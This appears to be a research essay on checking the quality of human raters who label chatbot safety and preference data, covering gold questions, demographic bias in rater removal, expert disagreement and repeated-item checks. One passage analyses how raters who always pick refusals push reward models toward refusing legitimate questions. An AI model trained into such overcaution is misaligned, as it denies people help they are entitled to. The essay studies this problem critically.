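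Neither sign requires an answer key, so a rater with unusual views about safety can pass. But in a companion analysis, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, the same team (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) mentions unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as a third sign. The researchers read the answers of everyone they flagged before removing anyone, which gave sincere dissenters some protection, but dissenters still had to pass a review that other raters didn't face.

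The method also misses some poor work. It won't catch a rater who leaves each conversation open for two minutes and then clicks a plausible mixture of answers, or one who reads carefully but misunderstands a question.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether three common ways of scoring raters could identify the 19 removed raters from their labels alone. The first uses each rater's average agreement with everyone else, corrected for chance. The second, CrowdTruth, also uses agreement but allows for ambiguous items. The third, MACE, is a statistical model that estimates how often a rater gives the true answer instead of following a habit, such as always clicking "no."

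On DICES-350, the average-agreement score and MACE helped only when the researchers removed about 4 percent of raters or fewer, roughly five people. Removing more made the classification less accurate, because the methods increasingly picked out people who merely disagreed. Removing raters with CrowdTruth quickly became worse than removing nobody. Most of the 19 raters had labels that looked like anyone else's, and the few who stood out gave nearly fixed answers rather than random ones.

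That last finding is partly circular, because Google's team had used uniform answers as a reason to remove people. But it points to a real weakness in measures of agreement. Just over 60 percent of the verdicts in DICES-350 were "safe," so someone who always clicks "safe" agrees with other raters fairly often. When Fleisig and colleagues added simulated raters who always gave the most common answer, MACE detected them on DICES-350, but the other two methods did worse than removing nobody.

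### If the expert labels were the answer key

Aroyo and colleagues compared each expert label with the raters' majority vote. The two differed on 34 percent of conversations. The expert said unsafe and the majority said safe in 30 percent of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4 percent.

Both figures are shares of all 350 conversations, or about 105 and 14 conversations. The expert and the crowd agreed on the remaining 231. The figures don't show what share of individual raters disagreed with the expert, because a conversation that 55 of 104 raters called safe counts the same as one that all 104 called safe.

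If Google had used the expert labels as an answer key, a rater who always gave the majority's answer would have matched the key 66 percent of the time, below CrowdFlower's 70 percent threshold. On a test of ten randomly drawn conversations with a pass mark of seven, that rater would still have about a 54 percent chance of passing. With 50 conversations and a pass mark of 35, the chance would fall to about a third.

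Real raters don't always side with the majority, and those who readily say "unsafe" would score better against the key, because the expert was the stricter party in nearly nine out of ten mismatches. The remaining labels would then look more like the experts' own, and Google would have lost much of the evidence that most raters saw nothing wrong with those 105 conversations.

The way the researchers combined the answers doesn't explain why the crowd was more lenient. They counted a verdict as unsafe if any answer was "yes", which should have made the crowd look stricter, because each extra question gave raters another chance to mark a safe conversation unsafe by mistake. The 14 categories in BeaverTails have the same effect.

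Using the majority vote as the key would create a different problem, because a rater who clicked "safe" every time could pass. If the experts labeled half of the conversations unsafe, the two mismatch figures imply that the crowd labeled 76 percent safe. That rater would then match the crowd key 76 percent of the time and pass, but would fail against the expert key, matching it only 50 percent of the time.

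The mismatch also depends heavily on which conversations the researchers chose. They drew from a collection written to provoke the chatbot, and picked about equal numbers with safe and unsafe labels. Ordinary conversations are mostly much less contentious. Experts and crowds differed on about a third of the conversations in DICES-350. If 5 percent of a chatbot's conversations were like those, and experts and crowds differed on 1 percent of the rest, the overall mismatch would be under 3 percent. The result is therefore more relevant to safety datasets, whose developers deliberately collect difficult conversations, than to chatbot conversations in general.

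### How a key can remove some groups more than others

If members of a group tend to share a view, they will tend to pass or fail a gold question together. Aroyo and colleagues found that some ethnic groups agreed among themselves more than others, although the ranking depended on the measure. On a measure that corrects for chance, Latine raters agreed with each other most. On two simpler measures, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least.

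*GRASP* (2023) calculated the ratio of agreement within each group to agreement between that group and everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that members agree with each other as much as with outsiders. In DICES-350, the highest ratio for an ethnic group was 1.14, for Latine raters. When the analysis also separated men and women, the highest was 1.26, for White men.

Homan and colleagues describe a conversation that Black and White raters judged differently. A user wrote, "let's look for the lynching tree," and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Seventy percent of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters.

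If this conversation were a gold question with the answer "unsafe," 30 percent of the Black raters and 64 percent of the White raters would fail it. If the answer were "safe," at least 70 percent of the Black raters would fail. Even if an expert agreed with the majority that the conversation was unsafe, it would be a bad gold question because the answer isn't clear-cut.

Homan and colleagues chose this conversation because it divides people sharply, and most conversations probably divide these groups less. But a pass mark can turn a modest difference in agreement with the key into a large difference in pass rates. Suppose members of one group match the key 75 percent of the time and members of another 65 percent. With ten gold questions and a pass mark of seven, 78 percent of the first group would pass, compared with 51 percent of the second. With 50 questions and a pass mark of 35, the figures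 are 84 and 28 percent.

Google's removals were also uneven, even though they didn't depend on the expert labels. The table compares the raters Google recruited for DICES-350 with those it kept.

| Group | Recruited | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Generation Z | 56 | 7 | 13% |
| Millennials | 36 | 8 | 22% |
| Generation X and older | 31 | 4 | 13% |
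| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |

With only 19 raters removed, the differences between ethnic groups could easily be due to chance. The gap between men and women is harder to dismiss, because a gap at least that wide would arise by chance only about one time in 40, though it is the most striking of three comparisons, which weakens the evidence. More men may have rushed, or more may have sincerely found nearly everything safe, which would have made their answers look suspiciously uniform.

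### Evidence from later studies

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked similar questions about AI-generated images. They recruited 637 raters in the United States and Britain, split almost evenly among 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Each rater scored about 50 images, each with its prompt, from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful."

The differences between groups were real but modest. When a randomly chosen Black rater and White rater gave different scores for how harmful they personally found an image, the Black rater's was more often higher. Rastogi and colleagues put the probability of a higher score at 57 percent, where 50 would mean no difference. The figure for women compared with men was 55 percent, and age made almost no difference. The groups therefore overlap a great deal, and a person's group is a poor guide to how they will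 answer.

The study's attention checks were five harmless items, such as a photo of an Irish dog for a prompt that asked for one. A rater who called everything harmless would pass all five, so the researchers also flagged people who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times, then read their work before deciding whether to keep it. This flag will probably send more people to manual review from groups that see less harm. White raters, for example, gave an average score of 0.77 out of 4 for harm to themselves, compared with 1.2 for Black raters.

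Which group sees more harm also depends on the content. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared members of a group targeted by a text with outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. If outsiders wrote the answer key, Asian raters could fail for being too strict on some items and Black raters for being too lenient on others.

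These studies measure differences in judgment, but not how many people in each group a gold test would exclude, on which there is less evidence. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 raters, 80 percent in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority, with some careless answers in both. As the groups disagreed about more items, MACE and other standard methods still recovered the majority's view but increasingly failed to recover the minority's. MACE's estimates of each rater's carefulness had a correlation of 0.58 with the true values, compared with 0.81 for a new model that allowed each group its own correct answer.

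The simulation assumed everyone in a group holds the same opinion, which makes group differences easier to find than they usually are. When Ivey and colleagues used real ratings, taking groups into account improved predictions about politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Their review of the offensiveness data suggested that people mostly disagreed for individual reasons, such as how they felt about swearing in an otherwise encouraging remark.

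Attention checks can exclude groups unevenly even though they don't test opinions. *Negative interpretation bias and emotional responses to positive contexts*, a psychology study of 203 undergraduates, excluded 65 people, 50 of them for failing an attention check. Those excluded were more likely to be Black or Middle Eastern than those who stayed. The researchers had no answer key that could have favored one group's views, so something else must explain the difference. The groups were small, so the difference may not recur elsewhere.

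Even projects designed to capture varied preferences can remove many raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes a large multilingual preference dataset, reports that researchers removed more than 350 raters who had failed multiple quality checks. In the training phase, 9.4 percent of tasks were attention tests, and two failures led to removal. Developers can show whether such removals fall unevenly across groups by publishing the number of raters in each group before and after, as Aroyo and colleagues did.

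### When experts have a better claim than the crowd

Google's experts knew the company's policy and had probably seen many more harmful conversations than most raters. A majority can also be wrong about a fact. If a chatbot suggests mixing two cleaning products that together give off a toxic gas, most raters may miss the danger an expert would recognize and think the tip is useful. Asking a hundred people instead of five doesn't help if few of them know the chemistry.

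Some of the 16 questions were also about Google's rules rather than harm. A rater may see nothing unsafe in a chatbot recommending a soft drink, but promoting a brand violates the policy. If Google wanted to enforce that policy, the expert's answer would be correct by definition, as in any prescriptive project. But as with BeaverTails, a mismatch this large would be a reason to clarify the rules before removing any raters.

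Policy training helps less when raters judge whether something demeans a group of people. Rastogi and colleagues compared their raters with people trained in safety policy, who had labeled the same images earlier. The trained raters missed many of the biased images that the more diverse raters considered harmful. In DICES-350, the experts were usually stricter than the other raters, so expertise doesn't consistently make people stricter or more lenient.

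The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the researchers favored images that divided the trained raters. They also knew nothing about those raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't tell whether policy training or personal experience explained the difference.

### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

The case for an expert key also depends on whether another qualified expert would write much the same one. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this in mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practicing together and discussing their differences. They then scored 360 chatbot responses to invented users with problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction, using a detailed rubric with eight criteria, each on a five-point scale.

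The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses rather than differences between raters or random error. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight criteria, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. Raters disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicide, and least about those on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

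Despite these low figures, the psychiatrists' scores deviated from the average by only about half a point. If most responses are of similar quality, even small differences between raters will produce a low intraclass correlation.

The psychiatrists' disagreement was large and systematic, though, on one criterion, how clearly each response stated the chatbot's limits. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses (92 percent) a 2. Expert A gave 170 responses a 4, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2.

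In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different clinical philosophy. Expert A's first concern was whether a response could hurt someone, and Expert A was satisfied if the chatbot avoided posing as a therapist and suggested professional help. Expert B cared most about whether the user would seek help, which a cold but safe response might discourage. Expert C emphasized how much users differ in culture and circumstances. Since a chatbot can't know these things, Expert C wanted it to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

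A quality filter could easily have removed Expert C, a psychiatrist consistently applying a defensible standard, as a careless rater. Expert C gave the same score 92 percent of the time, which looks like clicking without reading, and Homan and colleagues list frequent identical answers among their warning signs. If Expert A had written the answer key, Expert C would also have failed nearly every gold question on this criterion.

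The study is limited evidence against expert keys. It involved only three people, all trained in the United States, and each scored every response once, so we can't tell whether they would give the same scores again. They explained their standards after scoring, and may have made their reasoning sound more principled than it was. They weren't applying one company's policy, as Google's experts were, so the study doesn't show that Google's experts would have disagreed as much.

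Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have resolved the experts' disagreement. They argue that experts who talk until they agree may be conforming, and that a shared answer would require someone to abandon a clinical philosophy. This argument is more convincing for judgments of harm than for the dispute about limits. To judge how much harm a response might do, a psychiatrist has to imagine who will read it, and no rubric can describe every reader. But the dispute about limits is mostly about whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI. If the developer decided that it must, Expert A could apply the rule without agreeing with it, just as the BeaverTails raters learned to apply rules they hadn't chosen.

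Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical framework before they start, and storing it with their scores. An answer key could include the same information. A gold question marked "fails, because the response never says it is an AI" tests whether raters can apply a stated rule and lets them see which rule to dispute. If the key contains only a 2, a rater who gives a 4 can't tell whether they missed something or just disagree with Expert C.

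## Gold questions limited to clear-cut safety cases: an experiment on Prolific

If three psychiatrists can't agree on an answer key, a developer might test raters only on comparisons that hardly anyone would dispute. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) developed this idea for preference data in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. They proposed a way to choose the comparisons automatically, analyzed how raters would respond to a bonus for getting them right, and tried the method on 90 people recruited through Prolific.

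### Choosing gold questions by certainty

Liu and colleagues argue that a gold question should have an answer that is certain and should resemble the ordinary items. If careful people split evenly on a pair, as with their example of two similar essays on the history of the bed, the developer can't tell a considered choice from a guess. If gold questions look different from the ordinary items, raters can save their effort for the gold questions.

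To find suitable pairs, they use an existing reward model. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores of the two responses into p, the probability that a rater prefers the first one. The certainty of the pair is then

certainty = |p − ½|.

The developer ranks all the pairs by certainty and takes as many as needed from the top.

Suppose a user asks how to smuggle a weapon through customs, and one response refuses while the other explains how. If the refusal scores 9.2 points higher, p is 0.9999 and the certainty is 0.4999, almost the maximum. If one of the essays about beds scores 0.2 points higher than the other, p is 0.55 and the certainty is 0.05. Only the first pair would make the list.

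Liu and colleagues compared a reward model's choices with the recorded preferences in six datasets. In most of the datasets, the two matched on more than 90 percent of the tenth of pairs with the most certain predictions, and two other reward models gave similar results. A probability of 0.9999 from a reward model doesn't mean that 9,999 people in 10,000 would agree. If the match were 92 percent, about eight of 100 gold questions would have a key that contradicts the recorded preference. Some of those recorded preferences will be mistakes, but Liu and colleagues sensibly suggest that people check the list of questions before using it.

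The comparison was also easier than it sounds. The preferences in one of the six datasets, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4 rather than people. The researchers limited PKU-SafeRLHF, the successor to BeaverTails, to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response.

### Why raters aim for the pass mark

Under the bonus scheme that Liu and colleagues analyze, every rater receives a base payment, and those who reach a pass mark on the gold questions also receive a fixed bonus. The developer can't see how hard raters work, so they choose the level of effort that suits them. Since scoring far above the pass mark earns nothing extra, they have a reason to work only hard enough to pass safely.

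Suppose a rater reads 60 percent of the pairs carefully and guesses at random on the rest. If the gold questions are so clear that careful reading always gives the right answer, the rater will match the key on 80 percent of them on average. With ten gold questions and a pass mark of seven, that rater earns the bonus 88 percent of the time. With 100 gold questions and a pass mark of 70, the figure is over 99 percent. The longer test measures effort more accurately, but it also makes skipping 40 percent of the work less risky.

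The developer can respond by raising the pass mark to just below the score that the desired effort would produce. But then a rater who works exactly as hard as the developer wants will sometimes miss the bonus through bad luck. Liu and colleagues proved that under the best such scheme, the chance of this falls roughly in proportion to

1 / √(n log n),

where n is the number of gold questions. If the chance were 10 percent with 25 questions, it would be about 4 percent with 100. If raters' effort stayed the same whatever the pass mark, it would fall exponentially, to about 0.01 percent. A developer who ignores raters' incentives will therefore expect far too much from a longer test.

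Paying raters in proportion to their gold score avoids the sharp cutoff, and the developer's loss from not seeing raters' effort shrinks faster as n grows. Liu and colleagues object that proportional pay gives the developer less control over how much effort raters put in.

All of this assumes that people work equally hard on gold and ordinary items. It also leaves out raters who ask a chatbot, a problem that *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox (2026)* analyzes for work done with AI help. Suppose a rater needs 10 pence to make the effort of checking an item properly worthwhile, and checking always gives the right answer. If the AI is already right 95 percent of the time, checking raises the chance of a correct answer by only five points, so the rater must be paid at least £2 per correct answer to have a reason to check. If the AI is right 99.9 percent of the time, the payment must be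 at least £100. The paper proves that no payment rule based only on observed accuracy avoids this problem, and proposes audits that reward effort regardless of how often the AI is wrong.

### Ninety raters and two kinds of check

Liu and colleagues asked raters to choose the safer response in pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Each rater was to judge nine pairs, two of them gold. For 45 raters, the gold questions were the two pairs with the highest certainty. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence that identified the question as an attention check and specified which response to select. Each rater earned £1, plus a 50 pence bonus if they got both checks right. The task description mentioned the bonus and warned that the check looked similar to the other questions.

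The researchers then measured how often raters' choices on the ordinary pairs matched the preferences recorded in the dataset.

| Type of check | Accuracy of raters who passed both | Accuracy of raters who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that real gold identifies good raters better than attention checks do. They report no significance test, but the percentages make a rough one possible. The paper describes seven ordinary pairs, while its appendix lists only six, and six fits the results better. If all 45 raters in the attention-check group had answered seven, no division into passes and failures would produce the reported 90.3 and 83.3 percent. With six pairs, the real-gold figures fit either 30 passes and 15 failures or 15 passes and 30 failures.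 Thirty passes is more likely, because people who got nearly nine in ten ordinary pairs right should usually get two easier ones right. For the attention checks, several divisions fit, ranging from 12 passes to 43.

If 30 people passed the real gold, their 11-point lead has a margin of error of about nine points, so it probably isn't luck. But the claim that real gold works better than attention checks depends on the difference between the two gaps. That difference is four points, about a quarter of one answer per rater. Its margin of error is at least 11 points whichever division is right, so the experiment was too small to settle the question.

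Some conscientious raters may also have failed one of the attention checks. Its instruction was to select a response that helps a user hurt an ex on social media, although the task was to choose the safer response. The instruction appeared at the end of the user's message, where a rater could have taken it for part of the conversation. If careful raters failed for this reason, they would have raised the average accuracy of those who failed and narrowed the gap.

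The experiment also doesn't show that real gold made people work harder, though Liu and colleagues suggest it may. With 30 passes, the average accuracy of everyone who had real gold was 88.5 percent. The average in the attention-check group must lie between 83.3 and 90.3 percent, so it may well have been the same. To measure the effect of the bonus, the researchers would also have needed a group that wasn't offered one.

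### Who failed the real gold

The 15 raters who failed still got 81.1 percent of ordinary pairs right on average. Someone flipping a coin would average 50 percent, so most of them can't have been clicking at random. If the 15 were a mixture of coin-flippers and people as accurate as those who passed, about four would have been coin-flippers and 11 would have been good raters who slipped.

Two gold questions are too few to separate raters who guess from careful ones. Someone flipping a coin gets both right a quarter of the time, while a careful rater with a 90 percent chance of getting each one right fails at least one 19 percent of the time. Excluding everyone who failed would have raised accuracy on the ordinary pairs from 88.5 to 92.2 percent, but it would also have discarded a third of the labels. For real projects, Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold questions, or up to a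 hundred, which would make misjudging raters much rarer.

### Ordinary items that were also clear

The researchers chose the ordinary pairs for their clear answers too, keeping only those for which a reward model trained on this kind of data gave the recorded preference a probability above 0.9. This gave them a usable measure of accuracy, but it means the experiment tested whether people who miss very easy comparisons also miss fairly easy ones.

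Even this filter didn't remove every doubtful case. In one ordinary pair, a user wants to shame a political opponent during a debate. One response suggests quoting the opponent's past statements, and the other suggests digging up little-known information. The first is probably safer, but both help the user, and a careful rater might see little difference.

The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about contested items. Gold scores might still predict something useful about contested work, such as whether a rater gives a sensible reason for each choice, but someone would have to measure that separately.

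### When most pairs are close

Gold questions should have certain answers and resemble the rest of the job. These two criteria are compatible when most of the job is clear-cut, but they conflict when most pairs are close, because a question with a more certain answer is then less like the others. Liu and colleagues want gold questions to have the same format as ordinary items and to follow the same distribution. The 100 most certain pairs from a set of 10,000 have the same format as the rest, but they can't represent the distribution of the whole set.

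That makes it harder to estimate effort from a gold score. A refusal is usually recognizable from its first sentence, so a rater who reads no further might get 95 percent of clear-cut safety questions right. If we assume, as in the earlier example, that people either read a pair properly or flip a coin, we would conclude that this rater read 90 percent of the pairs properly, when they actually read none of them properly.

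A developer could compromise by choosing gold questions with less extreme probabilities. If careful raters match the key on 85 percent of them, 95 percent of these raters would still get at least seven out of ten right. Such questions require more reading and are harder to recognize as gold questions. But a reward model's probabilities are only estimates, and the less extreme they are, the more often a "wrong" answer will come from a difference in values.

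### A rater who always picks the refusal

In both of Liu and colleagues' gold pairs, the safer response declines to help. One user wants to harvest endangered species without attracting legal attention, and the other wants to upset an ex. Someone who always picked the refusal would pass both and earn the bonus. Choosing the more cautious response would probably also match the recorded answer on five of the six ordinary pairs in the appendix.

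This habit does little harm in a job of obvious violations, but much more when some requests are borderline. Suppose a job has 1,000 ordinary pairs, each with one refusal and one answer. In 600 of them the request is plainly harmful, and nearly all careful raters prefer the refusal. The other 400 are borderline, like the earlier question about how much of a painkiller is dangerous. Most careful raters prefer the answer in 300 of these and the refusal in the other 100. A rater who always picks the refusal scores 100 percent on clear-cut gold questions, but agrees with the majority on 70 percent of the whole job and only 25 percent of the borderline pairs.

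Raters who always pick the refusal would get a perfect gold score, but their labels would skew the reward model. If 75 percent of careful raters prefer the answer on a borderline pair, the answer has a reward lead over the refusal of 1.1. If one rater in ten always picks the refusal, the answer's share falls to 67.5 percent and its lead to 0.7. If one in three does, the share falls to 50 percent and the lead disappears. With any more such raters, the reward model would favor refusing, and a chatbot trained on it would become less useful to people with legitimate questions.

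The rater may sincerely believe that a chatbot should never discuss overdoses, or may reason that a refusal is always safer because it can't hurt anyone. In a descriptive project, either opinion belongs in the data. But the developer should know that the rater is applying a general rule rather than weighing each case, and can't tell the two apart using only clear-cut violations.

Part of the remedy is to include clear-cut items on which refusing is wrong. For example, a user might ask how to kill a frozen process on a computer, with one response correctly explaining how and the other lecturing about violence. If half of the gold questions were like this, someone who always picked the refusal would score about 50 percent and fail. These items need annotation instructions that count unhelpfulness as a fault, because a needless refusal may be a defensible choice if annotators are asked only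 which response is safer.

All the control items in the image-safety study by Rastogi and colleagues were harmless, so they had the reverse problem. The study's manual review is a useful model for handling flagged raters. Reviewers checked whether a mistake on a control item was reasonable, for instance because the rater had chosen "unsure" or explained the answer. Substantive comments could keep a rater's work from being discarded.

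### When a reward model writes the test

Choosing gold questions by reward-model certainty can also make the test one-sided unintentionally. Suppose an old reward model adds three points to any response that refuses. In one pair, the better response refuses and deserves a lead of seven points, but the model gives it a lead of ten. In another, the better response answers a harmless question that the other response refuses. It also deserves a lead of seven, but the model gives it a lead of only four. If the developer selects pairs with a lead above 9.2, only the first becomes a gold question.

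The key is correct in both cases, so checking the selected pairs for errors wouldn't reveal the bias, which shows only in which pairs are missing. The resulting test is mostly items where refusing is right, so it favors raters with the same bias as the model. If their labels then train the next reward model, and that model is used to select the next set of gold questions, the bias could persist or grow. Liu and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, because it covers a single round.

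*Dialectics of Alignment (2026)* provides a small example of a model that is stricter than people. Human raters independently labeled 76 responses that an automated judge had labeled safe and 76 that it had labeled unsafe. They disagreed with about 2 percent of the "safe" labels and 11 percent of the "unsafe" ones. If the judge's labels were used as the gold answers, raters would lose more points for being lenient than for being strict. However, this judge wasn't a reward model, and the researchers sampled its labels at random. Choosing the labels it was most certain about would probably have reduced the disagreement.

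A developer can limit the problem by choosing equal numbers of gold questions from different kinds of request, and by checking how often the keyed response is a refusal or the longer of the two. Another option is to choose items by human agreement. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations (2023)* used posts that every earlier rater, from every country in the study, had labeled the same way, and replaced them with new unanimous posts as the work progressed. This method doesn't depend on a model's bias, but it still excludes every post on which the countries differ, and those differences were the subject of the study. The exclusion is useful in a quality check because raters can't fail for sharing the views of their own country.

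### Clear-cut checks in other safety datasets

The cross-cultural study gave each rater two of these unanimous posts and two attention checks among 15 posts, and kept only the work of raters who got all four right. This strict rule would exclude about one careful rater in ten, assuming careful raters have a 95 percent chance of matching each unanimous post and never miss an attention check.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop? (2026)*, a study of hate speech in German TikTok comments, also used so few attention checks that one mistake could exclude a candidate. Its qualification test required candidates to pass at least 80 percent of the checks, and one was excluded for passing only two out of three, or 67 percent. The researchers also dropped a candidate who passed the attention checks but barely agreed with the others about the attitudes expressed in the comments, with an average kappa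 of 0.13. The six who remained passed every check in the main round but split four to two on a comment saying that a political party opposes "criminal Ukrainians."

Larger projects show the same limit. Rastogi and colleagues immediately marked 20 raters as low quality because they had completed fewer than 45 items or answered fewer than four of the five control items, and sent others to manual review. The main results use 31,980 of the 35,164 evaluations in the full dataset, which suggests that the researchers excluded about 9 percent. Chance-corrected agreement among the remaining raters was still only 0.24. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* rejected work that failed easy test questions and reported kappa values from 0.24 to 0.50 across the categories that people labeled. The checks may still have worked in both projects, since removing careless raters can't remove disagreements between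 careful ones.

Some projects don't use gold labels for preferences. The raters for *LLMAdBench (2026)*, which compares ways of placing advertisements in chatbot responses, answered two factual questions, including which version placed the advertisement earlier. The researchers collected new labels to replace any record that failed either check. Kittur and colleagues used questions about Wikipedia articles for the same purpose. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the researchers asked for written reasons for 28 percent of the preferences and removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons, copied and pasted them, or appeared to have used AI.

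### The case for a minimum standard

A test limited to clear violations is still useful. If a rater says that instructions for smuggling weapons are less harmful than a refusal, the developer has good reason to doubt that rater's other safety labels, whatever the developer thinks about painkillers or politics. Training on such errors is also dangerous. A rater who clicks at random will mark the harmful response as safer in about half of the clear-cut pairs, and a deliberate saboteur can do so in all of them.

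The test also takes little work to build and is relatively fair. A reward model can propose hundreds of candidate questions in minutes, and a person can check each one quickly. If careful raters get each gold question right 98 percent of the time, a developer who asks ten and sets the pass mark at nine would keep 98 percent of careful raters and pass only about 1 percent of raters who answer by coin flip.

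The floor works only if the developer uses it solely to decide whose labels to keep. A rater who scores nine out of ten has shown that they can recognize an obvious violation, so keeping their labels is reasonable. But the score doesn't justify reporting that the labels are 90 percent accurate, giving this rater's opinion more weight on contested pairs, or paying a bonus for the quality of work that the gold questions didn't test.

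## Checking raters without an answer key: repeated items and payment for agreement

Gold questions with clear answers don't check how carefully raters judge contested items. A developer could check this by having an expert relabel a sample of each rater's work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates that on close comparisons, the expert's answer provides almost no information about whether the rater was paying attention. The paper proposes showing raters some items twice and comparing each rater's two answers. An older idea from economics is to pay raters for agreeing with each other more often than they would by chance.

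### Why expert audits fail on close comparisons

In Liu and colleagues' model, a rater reads an item carefully with probability η (eta) and otherwise flips a coin. Let p be the chance that the rater prefers the first response after careful reading, and q the same chance for the expert. A careful rater matches the expert if both prefer the first response or both prefer the second, which has probability

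pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½).

A coin flip matches the expert half the time. Weighting the two cases by η and 1 − η gives

chance of a match = (1 + cη) / 2, where c = 4(p − ½)(q − ½).

The size of c measures how much can be learned about a rater's attention from the expert's answer. It is 0.81 when p and q are both 0.95, but only 0.04 when both are 0.6. The table applies the formula to three raters. The last row shows how many checks the expert needs to tell the first two raters apart, with a 5 percent chance of error in either direction.

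| | Clear items (p = q = 0.95) | Contested items (p = q = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Rater who reads every item | 90.5% match | 52.0% match |
| Rater who reads 80% of items | 82.4% match | 51.6% match |
| Rater who always flips a coin | 50% match | 50% match |
| Checks needed to tell the first two apart | about 190 | about 170,000 |

Precision improves only with the square root of the number of checks. Detecting a signal 20 times weaker as reliably therefore takes about 400 times as many checks. The ratio in the table is even higher because careful raters' results vary less by chance on clear items.

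The value of c can also be negative. If the rater has a 0.9 chance of preferring the first response and the expert has a 0.1 chance, c is −0.64. A rater who reads every such item then matches the expert 18 percent of the time and looks worse than someone flipping a coin.

Real jobs mix clear and contested items, so Liu and colleagues estimated how many labels an expert would have to check in actual datasets. For PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer (the predecessor of HelpSteer2), the expert would need to check 100 to 500 labels per rater to judge fairly reliably whether the rater was paying attention. Skywork, a curated collection with mostly clear preferences, would require far fewer. If each rater labels 1,000 pairs a week and the developer audits weekly, checking 100 to 500 labels per rater means experts redo between a tenth and half of the work. The developer could instead have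 experts do all the labeling, but their work would also need checking.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the auditor knows exactly what share of people would prefer each response. Such an auditor could compare the rater with the majority instead of with one expert's uncertain opinion, which would reduce the number of checks for the contested items in the table from about 170,000 to about 6,500.

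The estimate also depends on how contested the pairs are. The researchers inferred the preference probabilities from a reward model for PKU-SafeRLHF, from human quality scores for HelpSteer and from GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback, rather than measuring them by asking large panels of people. If people find these pairs clearer than these probabilities imply, fewer audits would be enough.

### Showing raters the same item twice

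To check self-consistency, the developer shows a rater some items a second time and counts how often the two answers match. This requires neither an expert nor an answer key. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that such checks are especially useful for subjective tasks. For example, a rater asked twice for the best ice cream flavor should give the same answer both times, even if other raters disagree.

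Attentive raters sometimes change their minds, and Liu and colleagues write the chance of this as δ/2 (δ is delta). A rater who flips a coin repeats an earlier answer half the time. The overall chance that a rater's two answers match is therefore

(1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2.

This is the earlier formula with 1 − δ in place of c. It doesn't include the probabilities p and q, because a rater can hold a steady opinion that many others reject. If δ is 0.1, attentive raters repeat 95 percent of their answers. About 110 repeated items are then enough to distinguish a rater who reads everything from one who reads 80 percent, however contested the items are. Repeats are more informative than expert audits whenever 1 − δ exceeds the average value of c.

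Repeated items can also show whether a 60–40 split comes from real disagreement or from random clicking, which give a reward model the same training signal. Attentive raters with firm but different views would repeat nearly all their answers. If four in five raters clicked at random, the panel would repeat only about 60 percent.

But this works only if the disagreement is between people. Suppose each careful rater is undecided and has a 60 percent chance of choosing A each time. A rater's two answers to the same item will match only 52 percent of the time, so δ is 0.96 and 1 − δ is 0.04. Since c for an expert audit of the same items is also 0.04, repeats no longer have an advantage.

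Liu and colleagues assumed that δ is small but did not measure it. They compared repeats with expert audits using simulated answers, so no one labeled anything twice. In their simulations of payment schemes, they set δ at 0.02 and tried values up to 0.2, so attentive raters always repeated at least 90 percent of their answers.

The formula also assumes that a rater who reads an item carefully the first time will do so again. If the rater's attention to the second copy is independent of their attention to the first, someone who reads 80 percent of items will read both copies of only 64 percent. The formula would then give 64 percent as the share of items this rater reads.

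### How often raters agree with themselves

Researchers rarely measure self-agreement, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did so for preferences between chatbot responses. Participants recruited on Prolific chose between two responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one response drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called one response "much better" and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better."

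If these people were fully attentive both times, δ would be 0.64. Distinguishing a rater who reads everything from one who reads 80 percent would then take about 1,900 repeated items instead of 110. That is still far better than an expert audit of 60–40 items, but it is too many for most jobs.

The same 68 percent would result if participants had read only 36 percent of the pairs and never changed their minds about those. The developer can't distinguish inattention from indecision using self-agreement alone, and would first need to estimate δ from people known to be careful, on the same kinds of items.

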